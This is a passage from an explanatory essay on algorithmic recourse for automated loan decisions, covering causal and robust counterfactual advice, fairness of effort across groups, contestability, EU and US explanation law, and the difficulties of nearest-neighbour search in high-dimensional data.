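In the last row, each extra unit of income adds half a unit of debt, perhaps because the applicant takes out a bigger mortgage. The two effects cancel, so the score stays at 20 however much the applicant earns. The applicant would have to earn more without borrowing more to reach the counterfactual's income of 50 and debt of 10. Karimi and colleagues therefore count holding a feature steady as an action, which may be difficult or impossible.

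In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a person has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The closest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these meet the requirement. By the researchers' measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the $5,000 directly.

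They also tried a simple causal model of the German credit data. For a 32-year-old man, the counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which also shortened the loan. They calculated that this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people, actions taken from counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the causal ones with logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. The researchers calculated these differences within a causal model they had assumed and fitted themselves, and they didn't test whether anybody who followed the advice would have got the loan.

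The causal view also distinguishes features that can change from those a person can change directly. A person can't directly change their credit score, but paying bills on time can raise it, so advice should recommend doing that. A method that marks the credit score as fixed would exclude this option.

### What the lender has to know about causes

Karimi and colleagues' method requires the lender to know which features affect which others and by how much, and to assume that no unrecorded factor affects several of them at once. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known.

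The lender can't tell from its files alone whether a raise would increase an applicant's debt. The files may show that applicants with higher incomes have more debt, but this could be because older people earn more and also have mortgages. A raise wouldn't make the applicant older, so it might not increase their debt.

Ignoring causes amounts to assuming that b is 0, so it doesn't avoid the problem. If b is really −0.25, the applicant works harder than necessary, and if it is 0.3, they earn 10 more and are refused again.

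A lender that knew only that b was between −0.25 and 0.3 could safely promise a loan at an income of 65, since a rise of 25 is enough for every value in that range. That rise might be nearly four times what this applicant needs. If b could be as high as 0.5, the lender couldn't promise a loan based on income.

It could still suggest paying off 5 of the debt, as long as this doesn't reduce the applicant's income. Karimi and colleagues show that counterfactual advice is reliable when the features it changes have no effect on the others. They warn that allowing only such changes would restrict people unnecessarily, for example by ruling out a second job.

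### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

Suppose the applicant borrows 5 from a sister, who doesn't report it, and uses the money to reduce the debt on their record from 10 to 5. The score rises to 30 and the lender approves the new loan, but the applicant still owes 10 in total. If they had paid off the 5 from their wages instead, the record and the decision would be the same, but they would be more likely to repay the new loan.

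König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance (a better decision from the model) from improvement (a better outcome in the world). In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who hides a cough with cough drops may get in but is just as likely to be infected, whereas vaccination reduces the risk of infection.

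Karimi and colleagues' method models how features affect one another, but it doesn't make this distinction. It searches only for actions that would change the model's decision, so it could recommend the cough drops.

Some real models reward changes that are unlikely to improve anything. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only income change that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. One of Ustun and colleagues' flipsets, for a 28-year-old, included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

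König and colleagues' method looks for the cheapest action a that makes

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

at least as high as a chosen target, such as 90%. Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying the loan, x is the person's record before acting, and do(a) means that the person actually takes the action. This requires even more causal knowledge than Karimi and colleagues' method, because the lender also has to know what causes people to repay.

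With a full causal model, the method can estimate the probability for one person. If the lender knows only which features affect which, and no unrecorded factor affects several of them, the method can estimate an average for similar people. It can match people only on features that the action doesn't affect. For example, to estimate the benefit of vaccination, it could match people by postcode but not by current symptoms, which vaccination can change.

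Improvement doesn't guarantee acceptance. The model may still classify a vaccinated visitor with an ordinary cold as infected. König and colleagues propose changing the model rather than withholding useful advice whose effect it would fail to detect. When they predict improvement for one person, the new model also uses that person's earlier record, which an ordinary model would no longer use. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their method led to both improvement and acceptance, but only given correct causal knowledge.

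The main argument for requiring improvement is that a lender commits itself to wrong decisions if it promises to accept applicants whose changes don't make them more likely to repay. Those applicants could also suffer, by getting loans they can't repay.

But some refused people don't need to improve. The model was wrong about the 15 people in Kothari and colleagues' example who would have repaid. These people need a way to contest the decision, which König and colleagues treat as a separate purpose. An explanation for that purpose should describe the model accurately and include features that nobody can change, such as age. König and colleagues also accept that fooling a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable.

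### Assumptions hidden in the advice

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that explanations that include only a few features are useful only under assumptions that people easily overlook.

A change in a feature doesn't always correspond clearly to something a person can do. Karimi and colleagues borrow an example in which a new job may raise someone's income but also reset their length of employment, which the model may count against them. If the explanation gives only a target income, the person can't tell whether to change jobs or ask for a raise, and only one of these may work.

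Training data alone can't show how hard it is for a person to change one feature compared with another. Dividing income and debt by their spread among past applicants puts them on one scale, but doesn't reveal whether this applicant would find it easier to earn 10 more or repay 5.

Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that changing a feature affects only the decision at hand. A second job might raise the applicant's income enough to get the loan but leave them no time to look after their children, and the model accounts only for the income.

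The remaining assumptions are about the model. It has to stay the same while the person acts, and changes in one direction have to keep helping, which wasn't true for the borrower using 99% of their credit. It also has to give only a yes or no. If the lender instead charged lower interest for higher scores, an applicant who stopped at 30 might pay more than one who reached 35.

Trying to satisfy these assumptions creates other problems. Barocas and colleagues describe a paradox. The explanations are meant to respect people's autonomy, but a lender that wants to suggest suitable actions has to learn about the applicant's life or guess what matters to them, and either could intrude on that autonomy. Choosing which features to mention also gives the lender unchecked power. Fuller explanations would reduce that power but reveal more of a model the lender wants to keep secret.

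Short explanations can also fail because they leave out features that the model uses. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that someone might follow a flipset's advice and unknowingly change an unlisted feature in a way that cancels the gain. They suggest listing what must stay the same or asking for slightly more than the minimum change.

### Fitting the advice to the person

The applicant usually knows better than the lender what they can change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking applicants about this before the search begins. Applicants can mark the features they can't change, rank the others by difficulty or give each a difficulty score. Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since lying would only get them unsuitable advice.

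Marking a feature as impossible is a hard constraint, which removes it from the advice. Rankings and scores are soft constraints, which become weights in the cost:

cost = Σ wᵢ × (cost of changing feature i)

Suppose changing income or debt by one unit has a basic difficulty of 1, and the applicant considers debt three times as hard to change. Earning 10 more then has a difficulty of 10 and paying off 5 of the debt has a difficulty of 15, so the program recommends earning more. If the applicant marks income as impossible to change, it recommends paying off the debt. If the debt also can't fall below 8, the program can't recommend anything.

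In experiments on synthetic and real data, Budde and colleagues found that hard constraints could make recommendations much less likely to change the decision and less plausible. Soft constraints did less damage, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the features that people least wanted to change. They also found differences between social groups that a standard analysis would hide.

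A method that ignores an applicant's limits can count "earn 10 more" as a success even when the applicant can't do it, so a lower success rate under hard constraints isn't necessarily a fault of personal advice. In a causal model, hard constraints can also rule out more than the actions they name, because an applicant who can't change their income also loses the effect that change would have had on their debt.

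In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) also argues that the cost of an action depends on the person. Beretta presents Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool in which people change features themselves and see how the decision changes. The tool sets no limits of its own and relies on users to judge which changes are realistic.

The thesis also counts time as part of the cost of causal recourse. If the applicant needs a degree to earn 50, the raise could be four years away, while paying off 5 of debt might take one year. A method that measures only the size of the change would miss this difference, which may be decisive for someone who needs the loan this year.

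### Supplying missing information

Some people can change a lender's decision by disclosing more information, without changing anything in their lives. The lender may have asked only for basic facts, and the applicant may have left out a guarantor or a savings account to save time or protect their privacy.

*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) chooses which missing feature to ask for next based on how much it would add to the explanation relative to the burden of obtaining it. That burden can include the applicant's time and loss of privacy. Earlier methods chose features mainly to improve the prediction.

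One method uses the outcome's Markov blanket, which is a set of features. Once these are known, the other features give no further information about the outcome. In a causal graph, the blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

A feature in the blanket can be useless until another feature is known. Suppose a missed payment can result from either unreliability or illness. Before the lender knows about the missed payment, a past illness may have no bearing on whether the applicant is reliable. Afterwards, evidence of the illness offers an explanation other than unreliability and may change the decision. Galwaduge and Samarabandu treat a feature that currently makes no difference as a clue to what the lender should ask about next.

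The paper reports that on seven public datasets, mostly about finance and medicine, its method needed substantially fewer features than existing methods, with similar accuracy and more actionable recourse. However, its formal definition of available recourse counts any known feature in the blanket that could change the decision, even one the person can't alter, so age could count as recourse.

An applicant may also act on advice based on an incomplete application, then find that a missing fact makes it wrong. Galwaduge and Samarabandu use past cases to estimate how often such advice stays valid once all the features are known, and calculate how many cases are needed for a guarantee. The estimate could help the applicant decide whether to act now or provide more information first.

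## Whether recourse lasts, who bears its cost and what the law requires

Recourse takes time, and the lender may have a different model by the time the applicant returns. Suppose the applicant spends a year raising their income from 40 to 50, which brings their score to 30. During that year, the lender retrains the model on newer loans, and the new version requires a score of 32. The lender then refuses the applicant again, even though they did everything it advised.

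*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) examined models retrained on corrected data and on data from other years or places. All three kinds of update could invalidate earlier advice, including advice from causal methods. The paper also proves a trade-off between how much change the advice requires and how likely it is to become invalid. The closest counterfactual requires the least change, but it lies on the decision boundary, so even a slightly stricter model would reject it.

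### A safety margin against retraining

The obvious protection is to exceed the current requirement. An income of 52 would have met the new requirement of 32, but if the lender had kept the old one, the applicant would have earned 2 more than necessary.

Retraining can change the coefficients as well as the threshold. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for advice that holds up under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Their method, ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), chooses the altered application x″ that minimises

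max over δ of [penalty if the model with coefficients w + δ refuses x″] + λ × cost(x, x″)

where x is the query, w is the current list of coefficients and δ is a change to them within chosen limits. The program finds the δ that does most harm to its current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats. For a neural network, it first needs a linear approximation from LIME.

Suppose each coefficient of the loan model could move by up to 0.1. In the worst case for the applicant, the income coefficient is 0.9 and the debt coefficient is 2.1, which gives the query a score of 36 − 21 = 15. The applicant now needs 15 more points instead of 10, which means earning 16.7 more instead of 10, or paying off 7.1 of the debt instead of 5. When scaled by the MADs from cases A to D, the two original options tied, but paying off debt is now the smaller change (2.9 against 3.3). This is because each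 coefficient is multiplied by its feature's value, so a shift in the coefficient affects the score more as income rises and less as debt falls.

Upadhyay and colleagues generated advice from one model and checked it on a second model trained on different data. For logistic regression, the table shows the share of advice that still worked on the second model and the average cost of the advice. Cost is the sum of the changes in all the features.

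| Data for the second model | Wachter's method | Ustun's method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, errors corrected | 54%, cost 1.02 | 53%, cost 0.85 | 94%, cost 3.13 |
| Small business loans, different years | 31%, cost 3.57 | 16%, cost 1.50 | 98%, cost 3.14 |
| Student grades, different school | 29%, cost 8.37 | 43%, cost 5.29 | 67%, cost 10.88 |

The second model was trained only on the new data, so these changes are more severe than a routine update that adds a few months of loans to an existing file. Even so, correcting coding errors in the credit data was enough to invalidate almost half of the ordinary advice.

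Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR achieves this without substantially increasing costs. That is true of the business loans when ROAR is compared with Wachter's method, but on the credit data the robust advice cost three times as much. Under a second cost measure, which simulates people's judgments of which features are harder to change, it cost twelve times as much (0.36 against 0.03). They also prove an upper limit on the extra cost, but it is very loose, because at 95% confidence one of its terms is 1.22 times the greatest distance between any two possible inputs.

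ROAR was less reliable for a neural network. On the credit data, only 78% of its recommendations changed the first model's decision, probably because the linear approximation was poor, and 72% changed the second model's.

Guarding against the worst case can be wasteful if the worst case is unlikely. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes methods that treat future coefficients as a probability distribution, and *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) cites work by Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango that gives the probability that recourse will still work after the model changes. For example, if the lender expects the next threshold to follow a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 33.3 has a 95% chance of being enough, and 34.7 has a 99% chance. These probabilities are only as accurate as the lender's forecast of how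 retraining will change the threshold.

In all these methods, the applicant has to achieve the extra margin, although the lender decides when to retrain. A lender could take on the risk by honouring its advice for a fixed period, so that anyone who reached 30 within the year would get the loan whatever the new model required. This requires no new algorithm, but the lender would have to accept some applicants whom its latest model classifies as too risky.

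### Similar people who get opposite advice

"Robust" in this literature also means that a small difference between two applicants should make only a small difference to their advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that robustness in this sense can be incompatible with giving useful advice.

A hypothetical lender approves small loans of up to 10 and secured loans of 20 or more, but nothing in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most 6, so someone who wants 13 can get a loan only by asking for less, and someone who wants 17 only by asking for more. If the advice changed smoothly from "ask for less" to "ask for more", it would have to pass through "change nothing" somewhere between 14 and 16. An applicant given that advice would be refused, even though a change in either direction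 could get them a loan. Useful advice therefore has to switch abruptly from one direction to the other, and two people who ask for 14.9 and 15.1 may receive opposite recommendations.

The theorem is that for any reasonable measure of what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no method can give advice that is both useful and continuous. It covers counterfactuals as well as feature scores, since the difference between a counterfactual and the query is a list of feature changes. A counterfactual always gives useful advice if any change within reach is useful, so for such a model the advice must be discontinuous. Under weak conditions, the discontinuities occur only at queries where two or more counterfactuals tie for closest.

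Exact ties are rare, but applicants near one can still get very different advice from similar applicants on the other side of it. The problem disappears if closeness is Euclidean and the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved applications stays inside it. The original loan model has a convex approved region, as does any linear model, but few other models in use would. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people the whole set of options. The applicants at 14.9 and 15.1 would then both be told "10 or less, or 20 or more".

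### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop being good because people follow it. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's error rate before and after refused people act on their counterfactuals. The paper starts with the most accurate classifier possible, which approves anyone at least 50% likely to repay. The closest counterfactual moves people to the decision boundary, where the chance of repayment is exactly 50% and the classifier is least certain.

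They consider two extremes. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as anyone else with those features. In the "defiant" case, their chance of repaying stays the same, as it would for the applicant who borrowed secretly from a sister. If R is the group of refused people who follow the advice, the error rate rises by

- ½ × P(in R) − P(in R and would originally have repaid), in the compliant case
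- P(in R and would have defaulted) − P(in R and would have repaid), in the defiant case

Neither can be negative, because refused people were less than 50% likely to repay. If 100 refused people each have a 20% chance of repaying, refusing them all is a mistake in 20 cases. If they comply, the lender approves them all and 50 default, which is 30 more errors than before. If they defy, the lender still approves them all but 80 default, which is 60 more errors than before.

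Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial", and they report that the error rate also rose in a large majority of their experiments on simulated and real data. The conclusion is hard to avoid in the defiant case, but in the compliant case it depends on treating an error as a harm and all errors as equal. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs. The lender then breaks even on the 100 compliant people, as it did when it refused them, but 50 of them have had a loan they could repay and 50 have defaulted. We can't tell from an error rate whether that is worse than refusing everybody.

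The lender may also respond by raising its threshold. Suppose applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming any likelier to repay. If the lender foresees this and raises the threshold from 30 to 40, only people who already had at least 30 can reach it. The same people get loans as before, but some now have to work for an approval they would once have received automatically. Fokkema and colleagues prove that in this defiant case, the lender's best strategy leaves the error rate the same as without recourse, so the applicants' effort achieves nothing overall. In the compliant case, a strategic lender makes fewer errors because its higher threshold leads people to become better borrowers.

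A lender that doesn't foresee this may discover it when it retrains its model. If many people who climbed to 30 default, the next model is likely to require more than 30, and reaching 30 will no longer be enough for later applicants who were advised to do so.

### Unequal effort between groups

Recourse can require more effort from one group than another, even if the model treats the groups alike by the usual measures. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a loan, and the model approves five of each. The refused men all score 28 and the refused women all score 18. Approval rates are equal, so the model satisfies statistical parity, a common fairness criterion. But each refused man needs to earn 2 more, and each refused woman 12 more. Statistical parity misses this difference because it depends only on which side of the boundary people are on, not on how far they are from it. Criteria that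 compare error rates also ignore this distance.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define a group's burden as the average, over its refused members, of the least effort that would get each of them approved. For a linear score with freely changeable features, the least effort is

(points short) / √(Σ wᵢ² / cᵢ)

where wᵢ is the coefficient of feature i and cᵢ is how hard that feature is to change. With both features equally hard, the applicant's effort is 10/√5 = 4.5, the Euclidean distance to the closest counterfactual.

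Fang and colleagues studied 9,195 US mortgages made in 2018 to borrowers recorded as male or female. The two groups had nearly identical default rates and credit scores. They trained logistic regression models to satisfy each of three standard fairness criteria, and under all three, refused women tended to be farther from approval than refused men.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The difference between the distributions of men's and women's efforts averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The data include only granted loans, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. "Refused" here means that the researchers' model predicted a default, so the study doesn't measure what real rejected applicants faced.

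Fang and colleagues then added the difference between the groups' average efforts to the training penalty. This cut the gap by more than half and had little effect on accuracy. A causal version, which includes the knock-on effects of each change, cut the gap by more than 90%, but accuracy fell further and the lender's expected losses were higher.

Neither figure shows that the groups became that much more alike. In logistic regression, the causal gap equals the ordinary gap divided by a factor that is the same for everyone. Training can therefore shrink the causal gap by reducing causal effort for both groups, while women still need the same multiple of men's effort. At the setting where the average causal gap first fell by more than 90%, one measure of the difference between the two full distributions had risen from 0.314 to 0.375, though it varied widely between runs. An average over refused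 people also falls if the model starts refusing people who previously only just qualified. Fang and colleagues think their non-causal penalty may do this, since the lender's losses fell along with its revenue.

They don't consider a difference in effort between groups to be proof of unfair treatment, because one group may be farther from the decision boundary for reasons relevant to repayment.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), describes a related problem, in which a model reaches equal outcomes by unequal reasoning. For example, the loan model might multiply debt by 2 for one group and by 3 for another. Two people, one from each group, who each earn 60 and owe 5 would score 50 and 45, and both would get the loan. But a refused applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 would need to earn 10 more in the first group and 20 more in the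 second.

Other researchers try to make the advice fair without changing the model. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people with similar finances, one of whom is told to earn 10,000 more while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar counterfactuals. Group fairness requires recourse to be equally effective across protected groups and to give each group about the same number of options. Their method learns by trial and error to generate counterfactuals that meet both requirements. They report that it succeeded on three benchmark datasets while keeping the counterfactuals plausible and close to the original cases.

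The example of the two loan sizes shows that a single piece of advice per person can't always be individually fair, which is a second reason to offer several options. Fair advice is also more limited than a fair model, because advice can't change how far people are from approval. If the refused women are 12 away and the men 2, a program could make the recommendations equal only by telling the men to change more than they need to.

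### Challenging a past decision

Some people who are refused don't want advice, because they think the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. It defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. To start a review, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error.

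Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different counterfactuals, because a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features that people can't change. Someone seeking recourse also takes the decision as given and cooperates with the lender. When someone contests the decision instead, they oppose the lender, who then has more reason to pick a counterfactual that reveals little.

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals against three kinds of error, one of which is discrimination. They argue that "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is enough to demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have led to an interview. But a model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. Ruling out discrimination therefore means testing every combination of features, which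 is seven combinations for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten.

Their second kind of error is a pattern that holds in general but not for this person. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows all this.

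The third is a mistake in the data or the calculation, such as a clerk typing a debt of 10 instead of 5. The counterfactual with a debt of 5 reveals the mistake, but the one with an income of 50 doesn't reveal it, though it is equally true of the model. Huang and Grote point out that it would be simpler and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

One proposed remedy is to let people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit protects privacy and makes the model harder to copy. The proposal does not specify how much this should cost or who should pay.

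The argument is convincing about a single counterfactual chosen by the lender, but the remedy is weaker than it looks for detecting discrimination. A model that never sees race will give the same answer whatever race the person enters, even if it relies on postcodes that closely track race. Huang and Grote mention such proxies only in passing. Finding them takes data on many applicants, which questions about one person cannot supply. A counterfactual also cannot show that the lender misjudged someone who would have repaid. That person needs evidence about themselves, such as years of rent paid on time.

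### Legal duties to explain

Neither EU nor US law requires lenders to give counterfactuals, although the EU's highest court has named something very similar as an acceptable explanation.

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

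The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. For profiling of this kind, the Court added, a national court might find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

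"With an income of 50 or a debt of 5, you would have got the loan" seems to fit that description. But the Court offered this kind of explanation as one possibility, and didn't require the changes to be minimal, achievable or still valid next year. It also tied the explanation to the person's rights to express a view and contest the decision, and Huang and Grote think a single counterfactual serves that purpose badly. Article 15 also gives people a copy of their data, so an applicant in the EU could find the clerk's mistake that way.

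Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention altered inputs, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

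Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The right is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so postponing them doesn't by itself postpone the right. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and lenders may argue that nobody can rely on it until the rules for classifying systems apply.

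In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the rule's official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a complex algorithm does not justify giving vague reasons, and that choosing the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if it doesn't reflect the actual reason. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

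Fang and colleagues argue that these notices presuppose that a rejected applicant can work out what would have to change. An applicant whose notice gave "income" and "debt" as the reasons would know which factors mattered, but not how much either would have to change.

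## Why examples are costly when inputs have many dimensions

The loan model has two features, so one line of algebra is enough to find the closest approved application, and an applicant can read the answer at a glance. A real credit file may hold hundreds of features, and a photograph has thousands of pixel values. More dimensions can cause four problems: finding stored cases takes longer, deciding which of them is most similar becomes harder, altered cases stop looking real, and people struggle to read the result. These problems don't always increase together. People can take in a photograph easily, even though altering one convincingly is hard. A table with 400 columns is easy to alter but tiring to read.

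### Searching a large file

An exact search compares the query with every stored case. For a million past applications with 1,000 features each, it must compute and square a billion differences to produce one explanation. A computer can do this quickly for one applicant, but an auditor who wants neighbours for ten thousand refusals needs ten trillion of these calculations. A method such as COLE, which compares feature contributions, must also compute those contributions for every stored case, and recompute them whenever the lender retrains the model.

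Approximate search avoids most of the comparisons. A common kind of index, HNSW, links each stored case to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at one case, repeatedly follows the link that leads closest to the query, and stops when no link leads closer. *Hidden relationships in a document-derived property graph* (2026) describes a document search system that compares the query with every embedding while it holds fewer than roughly 100,000, because up to that size a full scan takes less computation than the index. Beyond that, the system uses the index to find candidates, then ranks them by exact distance.

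An approximate search can miss the true nearest case. This hardly matters when looking for a similar case, since the second nearest is usually about as informative, but it matters more for the nearest unlike neighbour. If the search missed B, at a distance of 5.8 from the query, and returned Q, at a distance of 10, the applicant would seem much farther from approval than they are.

### When every case is almost equally far away

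Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the cases are random points in a cube with d dimensions. For one feature, the squared difference between two random points has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 1/15 − 1/36, or 7/180. The means add up over the features, and so do the variances if the features are independent, as *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) sets out. The squared distance therefore has a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of √(7d/180). Dividing the second by the first gives

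spread relative to the mean = 1.18/√d

If features are independent and uniformly distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases is 84% of the mean with two features, 12% with 100 and 1.2% with 10,000. As features are added, large and small differences increasingly cancel out, so every pair of cases ends up nearly the same distance apart. Among 10,000 random cases, the one nearest to a given case is about a fifth closer than average with 100 features, but only about 2% closer with 10,000.

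*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) quotes a standard definition of an unstable search for the nearest case. The search is unstable for a margin ε if most cases are less than (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one. With 10,000 random features, it is unstable even for a margin of 5%.

Irrelevant features cause a similar problem in much smaller files. Suppose the lender scales income and debt to run from 0 to 1 and adds 98 random features unrelated to loans. Between two random applicants, those 98 features contribute about 16.3 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of 1.95. Income and debt together can contribute at most 2. The "most similar" past applicant would usually be someone who happened to match on the irrelevant features. Using weights from the loan model would fix this, because the model gives those features a weight of zero.

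But a small difference in distance can still reliably identify a related case. With 10,000 random features, squared distances average 1,667, with a standard deviation of only 20. A related case with a squared distance of 1,500 is just 5% closer than average in ordinary distance, but it is more than eight standard deviations below the mean, so chance alone would almost never produce a closer case. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that, in some settings with noisy data, the relative contrast between distances shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, but a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very probably the true one. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, which would be impossible if the neighbours were random.

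Even a reliable nearest neighbour can mislead. *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data* (2009) considers two classes with the same average but different amounts of variation. Suppose each feature has a variance of 1 among approved loan applicants and 4 among refused ones. The average squared difference between two people on each feature is the sum of their groups' variances, so it is 1 + 4 = 5 between a refused and an approved applicant, and 4 + 4 = 8 between two refused applicants. As the number of features grows, it becomes almost certain that a refused applicant's nearest neighbour is someone who got the loan.

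### Fewer directions than features

The usual reply is that features in real data are related, unlike the coordinates of random points in a cube. If a lender records 100 facts that all follow from income and debt, the applicants vary in only two directions, and distances between them behave much as they would with two features. The number of such directions is called the data's intrinsic dimension. For photographs it is far lower than the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

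Embeddings use this by replacing pixels or words with a shorter list of numbers. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), current text embeddings are typically 768 to 3,072 numbers long. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), several studies found that the intrinsic dimension of such embeddings is often much lower than their length.

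Low intrinsic dimension doesn't fully explain why searching embeddings works. The same paper found that approximate searches lost quality with as few as 32 dimensions, which is within the range of intrinsic dimensions reported for real embeddings. By the formula for random points, the relative spread at 32 dimensions is only 21%. Intrinsic dimension also may not stay low as embedding models grow.

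*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves a more hopeful result. The number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings, judged by how clearly they separate matching items from the rest, grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data adds about the same small number of dimensions. The theorem shows only that good short embeddings exist, so a lender would still have to test whether its own model had learned one.

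### Cases that are everyone's neighbour

In high dimensions, some stored cases, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Other cases, called antihubs, are not among the nearest neighbours of any case. A lender that explained decisions by showing applicants their nearest neighbours might show the same few past customers to thousands of applicants and never show some of the others.

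*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains hubs using data that follow a bell curve in every feature. With 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a case's squared distance from the centre is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. Seen from the centre, any two cases lie in almost perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre, or 2,000. A case whose squared distance from the centre is only 900 therefore has a squared distance of about 1,900 from a typical case. Because the angle between two cases is not exactly 90 degrees, the squared distance between them shifts up or down by about 63, so an advantage of 100 is enough to bring this case near the top of many other cases' lists of nearest neighbours.

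Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central cases then become hubs. Collecting more data doesn't help either. But many dimensions alone don't produce hubs. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere have none, because no point is more central than another. Hubs appear when some regions are denser than others, because a case's neighbours tend to lie in the denser direction.

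Salvy and colleagues found hubs in the image embeddings that researchers commonly use to evaluate generative models. *NeighborRetr* (2025) reports the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches text with images. Many images rarely appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of text queries.

One remedy is to rescale distances. The rescaled distance between cases i and j is

d(i, j) × μ̄ / √(μᵢμⱼ)

where μᵢ is the average distance from case i to its own nearest neighbours and μ̄ is the average of these values over all cases. Suppose a hub is 10 from the query and another case is 11 away. The hub lies in a crowded region, so its μ is 8, while the other case's μ is 12. For a single query, the ranking depends only on d/√μ, which is 3.5 for the hub and 3.2 for the other case. The other case now comes first. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating this correction until the μ values even out reduced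 hubs best in all 17 combinations of datasets and embeddings that they tested. Computing the corrections takes time proportional to the square of the number of cases.

Removing every hub may discard useful examples. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether hubs are always a nuisance. A typical refusal should resemble many others, and *NeighborRetr* tries to strengthen good hubs while reducing bad ones. An auditor who keeps seeing the same case can't tell from its frequency whether it is a good hub or a bad one.

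### The smallest change that alters a decision

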